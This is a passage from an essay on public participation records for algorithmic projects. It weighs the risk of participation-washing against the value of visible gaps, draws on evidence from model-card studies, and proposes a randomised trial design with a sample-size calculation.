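A fair objection is that people get credit just for filling in a form. The housing department could hold two workshops, change nothing, complete every field truthfully and then advertise its "full participation record". Most residents would see the claim without reading the entry that lists decision influence as "none", so the record would have made participation-washing easier.

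A requirement to show influence could also encourage staged participation. A manager who had already decided to treat damp as urgent could ask tenants about damp, wait for the expected answer and record the decision as the result of their input. And if a team spends ten of its 40 hours for participation on forms, it has 30 left to talk to tenants.

Supporters can reply that a blank field is at least visible, which gives the tenants' association or a journalist something specific to ask about.

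The evidence only partly supports this reply. Companies disclosed more when researchers asked them about gaps for the 2024 transparency index. On Hugging Face, however, more than four fifths of model cards had no section on limitations, and blank sections did not stop people from downloading the models. Visible gaps seem to matter when someone is responsible for asking about them and can impose consequences for ignoring the question.

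A standard should not award a badge or score for completeness. The public summary could instead report results, such as how many of the participants' requests the project team carried out. An auditor could contact participants from a random sample of projects, including some whose records look perfect. If a project involved nobody, making its staff fill in 30 fields would teach them to write filler, so they should be able to record that nobody was involved in one line.

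### A trial that measures conduct

The effect of documentation is difficult to measure, as an experiment by Liang and colleagues shows. They added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. There was no clear effect for the first batch of 26 models, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday, but downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16. The experiment measured only downloads, and the developers didn't write the cards themselves, so it couldn't show whether writing one makes a developer more careful.

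A trial of participation records would have to start before projects recruited anyone. A group of funders could randomly assign new projects either to keep a public participation record or to report in the usual way. Independent interviewers would ask participants in both groups the same questions at the end of the project and a year later. They would also check payments, minutes and the finished system. If researchers relied on the records, projects with records would look better because they had written more down.

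The main outcome should be one that participants can confirm, such as whether the project told them what happened to each of their requests. Other outcomes could be when the project first invited them, how much it paid them and whether it changed a decision listed in a plan written before the first workshop. The people judging whether a decision changed should not know which group the project was in.

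The trial would need many projects. Suppose half of ordinary projects tell participants what happened to every request, and the record raises this to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of projects in each group is:

n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

That makes 180 projects, more than the 131 in Mushkani's atlas. The trial would need even more if several came from the same organisation, because their results would probably be similar. With 20 projects in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large improvement, from 50% to about 90%.

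A government could run a cheaper trial while phasing in a new requirement. The UK introduced its algorithm standard in phases from March 2024. If it added participation fields in the same way, it could choose at random which departments start first and compare them with those still waiting. Every department would eventually have to comply.

A third group could keep the same record without publishing it. If private and public records worked equally well, the benefit would probably come from making teams plan, and small groups could avoid the privacy risks of publication. If only public records worked, outside pressure would be the more likely explanation.

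Researchers would also have to check whether projects promised less. A department that knows it must report on its promises may stop offering a yearly update, which would raise the share of promises it keeps but leave tenants worse off. The trial should therefore compare what participants received, the hours staff spent with them, and the hours spent completing the record.
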